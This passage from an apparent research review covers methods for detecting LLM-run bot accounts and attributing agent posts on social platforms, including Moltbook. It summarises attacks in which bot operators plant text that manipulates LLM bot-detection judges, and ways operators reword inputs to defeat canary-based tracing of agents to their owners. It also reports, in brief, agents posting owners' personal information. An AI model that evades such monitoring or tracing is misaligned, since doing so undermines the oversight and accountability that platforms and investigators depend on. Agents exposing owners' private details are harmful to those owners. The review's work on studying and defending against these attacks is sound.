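The paper recommends that a detector return "not enough text" when a post is too short for it to catch enough machine texts. The researcher estimates what share of machine texts the detector catches at a given length, and the detector isn't used at that length if even the upper end of the estimate falls below a chosen minimum. Only Binoculars at 200 tokens met a minimum of 50%, and no detector met a minimum of 80% at any length tested. The human texts used to set a threshold also have to resemble the posts under study. At 50 tokens, one log-likelihood threshold wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of news items.

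Trained classifiers handle short text better, at least when it resembles their training data. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), three classifiers reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.87 on 25 characters and above 0.99 on 250, but they were trained and tested on academic writing from a single source. *EnsemJudge* (2026) reports that detection of Chinese text improved with length up to about 500 characters, and that models trained specifically on short texts did better on them. Short texts remain a problem in mixed collections. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the most common length was 14 words for missed AI texts and 34 words for human texts wrongly flagged as AI.

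The most useful test for social media comes from *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026), which took real Reddit and Telegram threads and had language models write a message in place of a particular user's, imitating that person's style. The human and generated messages answer the same thread, so a classifier trained on these pairs can't tell them apart by topic. On new users from the same collection, the best classifier had an AUC of 0.92 for messages under 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150. On single fox8 tweets, which came from a different platform and operator, no classifier exceeded 0.72.

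Averaging the scores of all an account's tweets raised the best result on fox8 to 0.99, and 20 tweets per account were enough for about 0.97. Much of the error on a single tweet is noise that averaging removes. Joining the tweets into one document, as Yang and Menczer first did, doesn't remove this noise, because the detector then scores unrelated remarks as continuous prose. When studying accounts, it is better to exclude posts that are too short, score the rest separately, and average the scores.

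Even so, 0.99 is probably optimistic for the agents of late 2026. Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that the fox8 bots were relatively easy to detect because they ran on early models and exposed themselves by accident. In their own data, messages were harder to detect when they came from a larger model or when the model had seen examples of how the user replied in similar threads. An agent with a detailed persona file and notes from earlier conversations has plenty of such material. Detectors also still falsely flag people like Ines, who have a chatbot polish their posts.

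### People and language models as judges

When detectors disagree, having someone read the posts may not settle the question. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell human Reddit conversations from generated ones and failed to identify the human conversation in 39% of cases. They did not do significantly better with longer conversations.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social site where 80 of the 305 accounts were bots. The bots were trained by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. They weren't LLM agents, but people had to spot them while using the site normally. Participants reported suspected bots each day and didn't get better at spotting them. The researchers combined the reports,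 giving more weight to people who had been right more often, and reached a precision of 67% and a recall of 51%. They set those weights using the true identity of the accounts, which a real platform would know only for accounts it had already investigated.

Accounts that two people reported were more likely to be bots than accounts that only one person reported (63% versus 47%). But nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots, so human reports are better for finding accounts to investigate than for counting bots.

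A language model can read far more accounts than a person can. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) gave three small open models the profiles and tweets of 2,000 accounts, half of them bots, and asked whether each account was a bot. Llama 3 was right 91% of the time and Gemma 89%, but Mistral was right only 52% of the time because it labeled almost every account human. This kind of bias can vary arbitrarily between models. In the experiment by La Gatta and colleagues, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters found 9% of the bots, while one with 24 billion found 95%, mostly because it labeled nearly every account a bot.

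The verdicts also changed when Orenstein and Birman repeated their test about six months later. Llama had dropped to 85% and Gemma to 79%, possibly because the models had been updated. A study that uses a model as a judge should record the exact version and keep a set of known accounts for retesting the model.

A judge of this kind is also vulnerable to manipulation because the bot's operator writes the text it reads. Attacks that exploited this cut average accuracy by up to 48%, and Gemma's accuracy fell from 89% to 47%, which is worse than chance. As a defence, Orenstein and Birman built LSABRE, an ensemble of models. Several of the models first check an account's text for tampering. If they find signs of it, LSABRE adds protective instructions before the final judge classifies the account. Under attack, LSABRE was 86% accurate, compared with about 73% for Llama and Gemma without it, but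 it wrongly flagged 13% of human accounts.

The accounts came from *TwiBot-20* (2021), a Twitter dataset that predates ChatGPT. LSABRE's 86% accuracy therefore measures how well language models can judge older kinds of bot, and could be quite different on accounts run by LLM agents.

### TRACE-Bot, a combined detector

If every kind of evidence has its own weakness, combining them should help. TRACE-Bot combines most of them in four steps.

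1. It sorts the data on each account into profile, actions and tweets.
2. It turns these into features. The profile supplies items such as the creation date, follower count and verification status, and the actions supply the compressed sequence. Two text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, score every tweet, and TRACE-Bot keeps the mean, spread, highest and lowest scores, and the share of tweets above a threshold.
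3. GPT-2, an early open language model, converts the profile's text, such as the name, location and biography, into a list of numbers. A small neural network does the same for the numerical features, and TRACE-Bot joins the two lists.
4. A second small network converts the combined list into a probability that the account is an LLM-driven bot.

Wang and colleagues tested it on Fox8-23, which pairs the 1,140 fox8 bots with 1,140 human accounts, and on BotSim-24, with 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 humans. They used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. Accuracy was 98.46% on Fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24, higher than any of the 11 older methods they compared. They also tested what each kind of data achieved by itself:

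| Data used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text-detector scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile alone did as well as the whole system on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24, even though the paper calls the full model essential there. It is unclear how a name, a biography and some account statistics could identify a language model almost perfectly.

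### What a benchmark can teach a classifier

Part of the answer is that a classifier can separate the bots from the humans in Fox8-23 by learning the date of their tweets. The bots' tweets are from 2023, but Yang and Menczer took the human accounts from four older datasets, whose tweets date from years before ChatGPT. They chose older tweets because these were very unlikely to contain AI text. Any account in the dataset that was created in 2023 or comments on that year's news must be a bot.

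A classifier can learn topic just as easily. Most fox8 bots promoted cryptocurrency, and their biographies commonly mentioned it. Wang and colleagues illustrate TRACE-Bot with an account called "BTC Hope", whose biography mentions Web3. The system rated the account almost certain to be a bot, but a search for crypto slang would have flagged it too. Wang and colleagues trained TRACE-Bot on such accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues used them only to test their classifier, so its success on fox8 is more convincing.

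Older benchmarks have the same problem. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) found that a short series of yes-or-no questions about a few features nearly matched the best detectors on most Twitter bot datasets. Detectors trained on some datasets, even several combined, did poorly on others because they had learned more about how each dataset was collected than about how bots behave.

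Published detection scores are hard to compare because each was measured on its own test data. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 215 papers, cites detection accuracy above 98% in some experiments and LLM-assisted bots that evaded detection up to 29.6% of the time in others.

A researcher can check whether a detector could score well on a benchmark without recognising language models by training a classifier that uses only the date, the topic or the number of posts. If this classifier performs almost as well as the detector, the benchmark results aren't evidence that the detector recognises language models. A better test set would contain accounts known to be run by agents or by people, posting in the same weeks about the same subjects. Researchers can find some of the agents through disclosure labels, although operators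 who declare their bots may differ from those who hide them.

### From a score to a number of accounts

Most of these tests used about as many bots as humans, a balance that is rare on real platforms. Half the accounts in Fox8-23 were bots, as were half of those LSABRE classified, and *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) used equal numbers of AI replies and human messages.

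The detector in the earlier base-rate example, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, had a precision of 27% when 2% of accounts were agents. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 1,800 agents and 4,900 others. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.5% would leave 490 wrong flags and raise precision to 79%. Raising recall to 100% instead would raise precision to only 29%, so on a platform with few agents, most of the effort should go into reducing false positives.

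The published detectors can be put through the same calculation:

| Detector | Recall | False positives | Agents flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% | 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Stricter example | 90% | 0.5% | 1,800 | 490 | 79% |
| LSABRE, under attack | 85.5% | 13.0% | 1,710 | 12,772 | 12% |
| TRACE-Bot, on Fox8-23 | 98.7% | 1.8% | 1,974 | 1,719 | 53% |

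TRACE-Bot's row is uncertain because it is based on very few errors. The test set contained 228 humans, and TRACE-Bot's scores imply that it wrongly flagged four of them. The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.4%, which would put precision between about 30% and 80%. That range assumes that the 100,000 accounts resemble those in Fox8-23, which they wouldn't.

Yang and Menczer ran a detector on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815. If 2% of the accounts were LLM-run, or about 40, then about 775 of the flags would have been wrong even if the detector had caught every LLM-run account.

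Precision reported in a balanced test can mislead in the same way. One detector in the study by La Gatta and colleagues labelled every account a bot and still had a precision of 51%, so about half the accounts in that comparison must have been bots. Bots made up 26% of the site.

The share of flagged accounts can also differ from the share of agents. In the first example, the detector flags 6.7% of accounts when 2% are agents. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by recall minus the false-positive rate: (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 2%. But the correction depends heavily on an accurate false-positive rate. If the true rate were 6.7% instead of 5%, the same data would be consistent with there being no agents.

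### What a report of a detection should state

A report should first state whether it claims to have found automation, model-written text or autonomous posting. It should give the collection dates, the exact detector version, the threshold, and the minimum number and length of posts an account needed to be included. It should list accounts with too little text separately, because counting them as human would hide the fact that the detector could not assess them.

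The false-positive rate most needs evidence from accounts like those being studied. Researchers should report how many known humans they used to estimate it, where those people came from, and how closely their posts match the sample in date, language and topic. They should check the rate separately for non-native speakers, because Janga and Zhan cite evidence that detectors tend to flag their writing as machine-made. They should also report the expected number of false flags over a plausible range of base rates.

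Then someone should investigate a random sample of the flagged accounts, using evidence that the detector didn't use. Sampling only the highest-scoring accounts would make the detector's precision look better than it is. Rereading the posts isn't enough, because people are bad at judging from posts whether a language model runs an account. Better evidence would be a model's refusal message posted by the account, a configuration file or confirmation from the operator.

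In a hypothetical study, researchers sample 20,000 forum accounts, of which 12,000 have enough text to judge. Their detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of known users of the same forum, so they expect up to about 60 false flags. It flags 300 accounts. They investigate 100 of these at random and find independent evidence of a language model for 61. The other 39 remain undecided. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers can report that at least about half of the flagged accounts are probably LLM-run. They can't estimate how many agents they missed, because they didn't investigate any unflagged accounts. They also shouldn't publish the names of the 300 flagged accounts, because being named as a bot can harm a real person. Trokhymovych and colleagues similarly ask that nobody use their detector to ban accounts without human review.

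## Separating an agent's own posting from its operator's direction

Even a perfect bot detector would be of little use on Moltbook. It would flag almost every account, and the site is already presented as a place for agents. It also wouldn't distinguish Mara's agent, which posted because Mara told it to, from Tomas's agent, which posted because its scheduled heartbeat ran. On a platform meant only for agents, it is more useful to determine who decided to make each post. Some accounts are run by a person with no agent.

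### How people post as agents

Moltbook takes posts through its API, and anyone with a valid key can post by typing a command. Soon after the site opened, a Wired reporter infiltrated it by posing as an agent. In the first days, the leaked keys also let outsiders post under the names of other people's agents. Neither fact shows how many people posted in these ways. An operator with a real agent doesn't need to pose as one, since it is easier to tell the agent what to post, as Mara did.

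Moltbook's reverse CAPTCHA stops neither practice. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, describe it in the instructions they wrote for their own agents. When an agent submits a post or comment, the site can return a short maths problem written in words and broken up with stray symbols. The agent has to identify the two numbers and the operation, then send the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. The post stays invisible until it does, and ten failures lead to suspension.

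Five minutes is enough time for a person to paste the puzzle into a chatbot. An agent can also solve it as easily on its operator's orders as on its own, so a correct answer doesn't show who decided on the post. The puzzle sometimes flags the wrong account. Lewis (2026) reports in *Autoreflection* that Moltbook briefly suspended a prolific agent named eudaemon_0 for failing a challenge, although it had published comments far faster than anyone could type.

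The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and concluded that their authorship was "fundamentally ambiguous". In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to resolve this ambiguity using the times at which accounts posted.

### Measuring how regularly an account posts

An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, Li reasoned, while a person prompts an agent at odd moments. The method uses only posts, because agents can answer a comment or a mention at any time. For each author with at least five posts, Li sorted the posts by time, calculated the gaps between them in hours, and discarded gaps under one second as duplicate submissions. The coefficient of variation is then

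CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the mean gap and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Because the units cancel, hourly and daily posters end up on the same scale. Li counted a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left the accounts in between unclassified.

Three invented accounts show how the rule works:

| Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV | Classification |
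|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Autonomous |
| 0.5, 9, 1, 14, 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.54 | 1.11 | Human-influenced |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 28, 4 | 8.0 | 8.94 | 1.12 | Human-influenced |

The third account is a perfectly scheduled agent whose computer was off for a day, so the rule gets it wrong.

These figures were calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of gaps. Some software divides by one less than that number, which would raise the last two values to 1.24 and 1.22. For an account with only four gaps, dividing by one less raises the CoV by 15%, for example from 0.90 to 1.04. Researchers who use the rule should state which divisor they used.

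Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 authors from Moltbook's first two weeks. The method classified only the 9,838 authors (17.6%) with five or more posts. It labelled 15.3% of them autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% unclear.

### Why a scheduled agent can look irregular

A single interruption affects the CoV for a long time. Suppose an agent posts at equal intervals m times and once leaves a gap r times as long. Its CoV is

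(r − 1)√m / (m + r).

An agent that posts every four hours and misses a day, as in the table, has an r of 7. It would need 130 regular gaps before its CoV fell below 0.5, which is about three weeks of posting on schedule, and Li's data cover only two weeks.

The site shut down at the start of February, for 44 hours according to Li, so every agent that joined in January and kept posting had such an interruption. An agent that posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown would still have a CoV slightly above 1.0 at the end of the two weeks. One that posted every two hours would have a CoV of about 1.5. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but not the gap caused by the shutdown. If that gap stayed in the data, the rule counted many agents that posted on a regular schedule as human-influenced only because they were active both before and after the shutdown.

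Li's figures for shorter periods fit this explanation. The autonomous share was 47.9% for 3 to 6 February and 39.3% for 7 to 10 February, both after the restart, compared with 15.3% for the whole two weeks. Some of the difference is instead due to the length of the period, since accounts tend to look more regular over a few days than over two weeks. Even so, anyone quoting the 15.3% should know that the method gives more than twice that figure for a period without a shutdown.

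Agents also don't post at every heartbeat. If an agent posts at each heartbeat with probability p, independently of what it did before, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − p). This falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts at one heartbeat in four has a CoV of about 0.87, so the rule does not identify its selective posting as autonomous, even though nobody prompted any of the posts.

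Sources disagree about how often agents wake. Li assumes four hours or more, while Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, give 30 minutes as the default. Both can be right, because 30 minutes is OpenClaw's timer and four hours is the minimum time between visits in SKILL.md, Moltbook's instructions to agents. An agent could wake every half hour and visit Moltbook on every eighth waking. But the agents Li classified as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, and posting once every four hours would produce only six posts a day. Many of them must have been following another schedule, possibly one set by a simple script.

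Lewis accepts strict regularity as good evidence of automation but considers irregularity only weak evidence of a person. An agent may post off schedule because someone mentioned it, the site's rate limit made it wait and retry, the owner closed the laptop, or the owner's credit with the model company ran out. Lewis considers long comments published almost simultaneously a better sign of a machine. eudaemon_0 once published comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a millisecond apart, and 19% of the gaps between its 6,224 comments were under one second.

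Lewis's test shows that software sent the comments, since no one types that fast, but it doesn't show that the software acted unprompted. An agent would produce the same burst if its operator told it to answer everyone in a thread. Li's rule can also mislead, because an operator can write posts personally and have a script publish them every four hours. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts.

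### Checking the rule against other evidence

Li checked whether other signs of human involvement agreed with the timing. Some came from the text, including advertising, phrases that report a finished task, and exaggerated talk about being an AI. Others came from the owners' X accounts, such as having no followers. Neither set was associated with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.04 for both.

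Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, because an operator can order an advertisement and leave the agent to post it on schedule. But the same result would appear if timing had little to do with human influence, so it isn't evidence for the method.

The shutdown is therefore the main remaining evidence. Moltbook reset every agent's key, and Li treated the restart as a natural experiment, an outside event that happens to affect two groups differently. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that people returned first and that the CoV does separate them from autonomous agents.

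But the reset also affected scheduled agents. None of them could post until its owner installed a new key, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, but an attentive owner may still run an agent that chooses all its own posts. Li also cites the high autonomous share of 3 to 6 February as support, arguing that heartbeat agents needed no reconfiguring and resumed before the human operators did. This contradicts the claim that irregular accounts came back first because people had to re-authenticate them.

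The comparison may also be circular. An account that posted before the shutdown and again just after the restart has a gap of about two days in its history, which raises its CoV. Accounts that joined a few days later have no such gap, so the early returners would look more irregular even if every account ran on a timer. Classifying accounts only by their posts from before the shutdown would avoid this, though fewer accounts would have enough posts to classify.

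The dates of Moltbook's shutdown are uncertain. Li puts it between 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. Starting a day later would make it 44. But Lewis quotes a post dated 2 February, and Luo and colleagues downloaded 86,497 posts through Moltbook's API that day, so the site can't have been offline for all of either period. A researcher who wants to use the shutdown should first plot posts per hour to see when posting stopped.

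Li acknowledges that the method lacks ground truth. Researchers could ask operators for their session transcripts. They could also run agents themselves, prompt some posts and leave others to the heartbeat, and test whether the CoV distinguishes the accounts. The thirteen agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on a timer would be a start, though their timing was not perfectly regular, because the researchers sometimes restarted them by hand after they hit rate limits, and failed puzzles kept some posts from appearing.

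### Tracing six viral topics

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion, or plan the end of humanity. For each of six such topics, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest post that contained one, and checked the timing of its author's posts. Li also compared how common each topic was before and after the shutdown, reasoning that a topic people had to keep promoting would fade when they lost access.

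| Topic | Timing of first author | Fall in share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
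| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six viral topics began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that people staged most of what made the headlines. That may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it because Li could classify only four of the first authors. Among four authors picked at random from the 9,838, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%, and the chance that at least three would be irregular is about 39%. The mix of accounts that started these topics could therefore easily have arisen by chance.

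A fall in popularity doesn't distinguish human-seeded topics from others either. Li's rules classified a topic as human-seeded if its popularity fell more than twofold, regardless of the first author's timing. Hostility to humans was classified that way solely because of its fall. Yet talk of "my human", which Li attributes to a suggestion in Moltbook's own SKILL.md, fell further than three of the four topics classified as human-seeded. Posts after the restart also contained more promotion and less casual chat, which alone would shrink the share of many topics.

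The keywords were also broad. "Existence" and "awareness" counted as talk of consciousness, and the phrase "humans are" counted as hostility, whatever followed it. The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. An agent called Dominus probably wrote it, because Lewis cites a Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". If so, Dominus counts as human-influenced under Li's rule, even though on the same night it published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. Both findings could be correct, since a person may have asked for the post while software sent the comments.

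More direct evidence exists for some of the famous screenshots. Li notes that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, found that several were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. This method doesn't depend on the timing of posts, but someone has to check each screenshot individually.

### A rule with four warning signs

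Luo and colleagues needed to remove human-controlled accounts from a sample of 10,659 agents and tried two ways of finding them. One was Li's threshold of 1.0. The other flagged an agent that met at least three of these four conditions:

- It published less than 10% of its posts between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern time.
- It was silent for more than 12 hours in a row.
- Its number of posts per hour varied more than that of 90% of the sample.
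- It published more than 90% of its posts at the weekend.

This rule flagged 942 agents, or 8.8% of the sample, while the CoV rule flagged 2,142, or 20.1%. Both percentages are too low as estimates of human control, because each rule needs at least three posts per agent and only 4,197 agents had that many. Among those agents, the rules flagged about 22% and 51%. The CoV figure is close to Li's 54.8%, as expected from applying the same rule to much the same site. The gap between the two rules shows how much an estimate of human control depends on the definition.

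Requiring three signs out of four makes the rule less sensitive to a single outage, but each sign is unreliable with so little data. An agent that posts at random around the clock has a 30% chance of making none of its first three posts during the eight night hours. The sample covers less than a week, including the weekend of 31 January, so an agent that joined on the Saturday could easily meet the weekend condition. Using Eastern time for everyone also misjudges people elsewhere. Midnight to 8 a.m. in New York is 1 p.m. to 9 p.m. in Singapore, so an owner there who posts by hand after lunch would appear to be posting overnight, as a machine might.

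Luo and colleagues cite the timing of posts across Moltbook as further evidence of automation. The posts were spread almost evenly over the day, with 26.9% falling in the American night. People in many time zones would produce a similar pattern, so to show that an agent works around the clock, a researcher has to look at when that one agent posts.

### What a punctual agent takes from its operator

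Even if a method could pick out every post that a heartbeat triggered, those posts would still carry the operator's influence. Luo and colleagues compared agents' posts with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features such as topics, moral vocabulary, mood, sentence length and use of capitals. On 37 of them, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher. The whole texts of agents and their owners were also more alike than those of randomly matched pairs, with an average similarity of 0.288 compared with 0.205.

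These resemblances are faint. The strongest correlation, for the use of capital letters, was 0.174, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in the agents' ranking, and the median correlation was 0.067. Sparse data probably weakened the correlations, since the researchers had at most ten posts per owner and a median of two per agent. The direction of influence is also less certain than the paper claims. The paper states that the owners' posts came before the agents, but the researchers collected each owner's latest posts on 7 February, and some of those may have been about the agent.

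The resemblance did not depend on people controlling the accounts directly. When Luo and colleagues removed the accounts with a CoV above 1.0, 32 of the 37 correlations remained significant, though most of the remaining accounts had posted too little to have a CoV. They also split the agents in half by each of 18 measures associated with automation, including the regularity of the gaps between posts, and at least 26 of the 43 features still matched in every half.

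An owner's habits can reach an agent through its SOUL.md, through months of conversation, or through the documents on the owner's computer. Luo and colleagues favour conversation and everyday use as the explanation, partly because the resemblance between agents and owners persisted among agents with no public profile text. But they could not see private configuration files such as SOUL.md, and an owner can leave the public profile blank and still write a long SOUL.md.

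Some of this influence is unintended. About 35% of the agents published what looked like personal information about their owners, most often about their work. Nearly half of those posts were negative or mocking, so probably few owners ordered them. The language models may have made up a few of the personal details. These posts reflect the owner's life but not the owner's decision, so they don't fit a division into "human" and "autonomous."

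Wilson and colleagues tested the effects of deliberate configuration by running thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Every agent ran every 20 minutes and followed the same checklist for finding three interesting posts and commenting on them. One agent kept the default settings. Four had different personalities, four used different language models, and four had different operating rules. The rules determined whether an agent acted freely or first checked each action for accuracy and safety, and whether it kept any memory between sessions.

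| What the researchers varied | Shortest average post or comment | Longest average post or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Personality (SOUL.md) | 9 words | 261 words |
| Language model | 96 words | 216 words |
| Operating rules (AGENTS.md) | 66 words | 93 words |

The default agent averaged 92 words. An agent called Contrarian, whose personality file contained an instruction to argue, used 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the default agent. The operating rules mattered more for where agents posted. One cautious agent without memory visited 11 submolts, while an equally cautious one with memory visited four.

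There was only one agent per condition, so a small difference could be due to chance, for example if an early exchange kept an agent in one submolt. The instructions also varied slightly between groups, so the agents with different models differed from the default agent in more than their model. The gap between 9 and 261 words is too large for either to explain. It is also far larger than anything Luo and colleagues found, presumably because the researchers in this study deliberately wrote extreme personalities.

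A heartbeat timer triggered Contrarian's posts on Moltbook, but a researcher at Columbia University had decided that the agent would disagree. All thirteen agents had the same timer, so no one could tell from the schedule which one had been told to argue. A study that found Contrarian's posts might report that agents had begun to disagree with one another spontaneously.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

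On Moltbook, the easiest way to find an agent's owner is through the X account that claimed it. Luo and colleagues found such an account for 84.9% of the agents that had posted, but the account may not identify a person. Of the 18,651 owner accounts Li examined, 30.9% had no followers, and some of these were probably created just to register an agent. An undeclared agent on a mixed platform has no linked owner account.

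*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracing an agent to a customer account through the company that hosts its language model. An investigator with the proper authority, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, into something the agent will read. The investigator notes when the agent read it and asks the model company to search its logs for those few minutes. The logs include the model's input, so the canary should appear there alongside the account that paid for the call.

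If the operator isn't trying to hide, a made-up reference number is enough. In tests with conversations and hacking exercises, the researchers recovered every such code. An operator who expects the trick can have software reword everything before it reaches the model, which destroys the code. For that case, the investigator uses a secret combination of ordinary properties, such as a certain tone together with a certain topic, and a trained classifier looks for sessions that contain most of them. With five properties per test, the results were:

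| Setting | Found, no resistance | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewording | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewording, the operator knows the full list of possible properties and removes any that appear. This nearly defeats the method in conversations, the setting most like a social platform, because a short message has few places to repeat a property.

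False matches are a serious problem at the scale of a large model company. If 10,000 conversations are active during the search, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong sessions along with the right one. A stricter version, which requires six of nine properties to appear, reduces the number of wrong sessions to about 20 but finds the right one only 79% of the time. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a list of candidates for the company to investigate.

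The method was not tested on a social platform, where a public post would put the same canary into the logs of every agent that read it. A direct reply to one agent would work better, though others may read it too. The method also can't reach agents whose models run on their operators' own machines.

Identifying the software is easier than identifying the owner. For *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues built a website that recorded how visitors connected, what their browsers sent, and how they moved the mouse and typed. A simple classifier distinguished six agent systems from one another, from people and from ordinary web crawlers with 100% accuracy on that site. OpenClaw wasn't among the six, and agents that post through an API leave no mouse movements. Only the platform has the connection records, and they would show which program sent a post but not who owned the program.

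The model company's log, by contrast, could show both who owns an agent and who decided on a post. It records the account and the text the model received just before it wrote the post. For Tomas's agent, that text would include the heartbeat's standing prompt, and for Mara's it would include her order to attack the bridge closure.

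## Finding accounts that act together

Outside researchers usually can't look up which customer's agent wrote a post, as a model company can, so they compare accounts with one another for signs of common control. They look for coordination, meaning similar or synchronised action by several accounts beyond what independent accounts would produce. This can work even when every account looks ordinary by itself. But fan clubs and trade unions also act together, so coordination alone doesn't show deception.

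### From shared traces to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, proposed a general method and tried it on five influence campaigns, using traces as different as images, reposts and sequences of hashtags. With a null model added, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a trace that several accounts can have in common, such as a link, near-identical text, a posting time or a person they all reply to.
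2. Record how often each account left each trace.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Use a null model to calculate how similar the pair would be if the accounts were independent.
5. Keep the pairs whose similarity is improbable and join them into a network.
6. Divide the network into clusters and inspect them by hand.

Many studies have used a fixed limit instead of step 4. For example, *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search for accounts attacking Syria's White Helmets. The search linked accounts that had reposted the same tweet within ten seconds of its publication.

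Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) show in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* that fixed limits on similarity are misleading because active accounts resemble each other by chance. They weight each shared item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link used by 5,000 has a weight of 1.1, and one used by 10 has a weight of 6.9. They multiply each account's item counts by these weights and measure the similarity of two accounts as the cosine between their weighted counts. The cosine is 0 if the accounts share no items and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.

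Two accounts that choose hashtags at random look more similar the more hashtags they use, because both end up using the popular ones. Their hashtag similarity is typically about 0.2 with ten hashtags each and above 0.9 with 500 each. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74, but the probability of a similarity that high arising by chance was under 1% for the less active pair and over 90% for the more active pair.

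To get these probabilities, Silva and colleagues list every use of an item in a table with one column for accounts and one for items, then shuffle only the items. To save computing time, they approximate this by random sampling. Each account keeps its level of activity, and each item roughly keeps its popularity. They compare each pair's real similarity with 100,000 random ones, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001. Even so, 10,000 accounts form 50 million pairs, and up to 500 unrelated pairs could reach that value by chance.

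Combining several traces helps. The best of their eight variants multiplies a pair's p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, then multiplies the results for all of an account's partners. The second multiplication makes accounts with many partners look more suspicious, even if none of the pairs is unusual. An account with 100 partners and an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 for each scores about 10⁻³⁰, and so looks far more suspicious than one with a single partner at 0.00001.

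On nine known operations, this variant had an average AUC of about 0.75, but results ranged from 0.34 for an Iranian operation, which is worse than guessing, to 1.0 for a Venezuelan one. Even the average overstates how useful the method is. It can only assess accounts with at least ten suitable posts, which excluded half of the operations' accounts and 96% of the others. About half of the remaining accounts belonged to an operation, a far higher share than on any real platform.

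The clustering in step 6 can also mislead, because clustering software finds groups in any network, even a random one. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, searched data on 26 known operations and often found groups that were significantly denser than chance but weren't the operation. A dense cluster is only a reason to look at the accounts more closely.

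Iannucci and colleagues also worked out when a group is too small or too weakly linked for any method to find. Among independent accounts, the average of −ln p over all pairs is 1. For a small group of k accounts among n, no test is reliable unless the group's average exceeds 1 by at least

√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

For 20 accounts among 10,000, the required excess is 0.81, equivalent to a typical p-value of about 0.16 per pair. For five accounts, it is 1.95, equivalent to a p-value of about 0.05. A large group can therefore be detected even if no pair in it looks remarkable. Methods fast enough for real data may need a stronger signal, and the formula assumes that pairs are independent, which is doubtful for pairs that share an account. Combining M independent traces of equal strength divides the required excess by √M, so four traces halve it.

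### Traces that survive rewording

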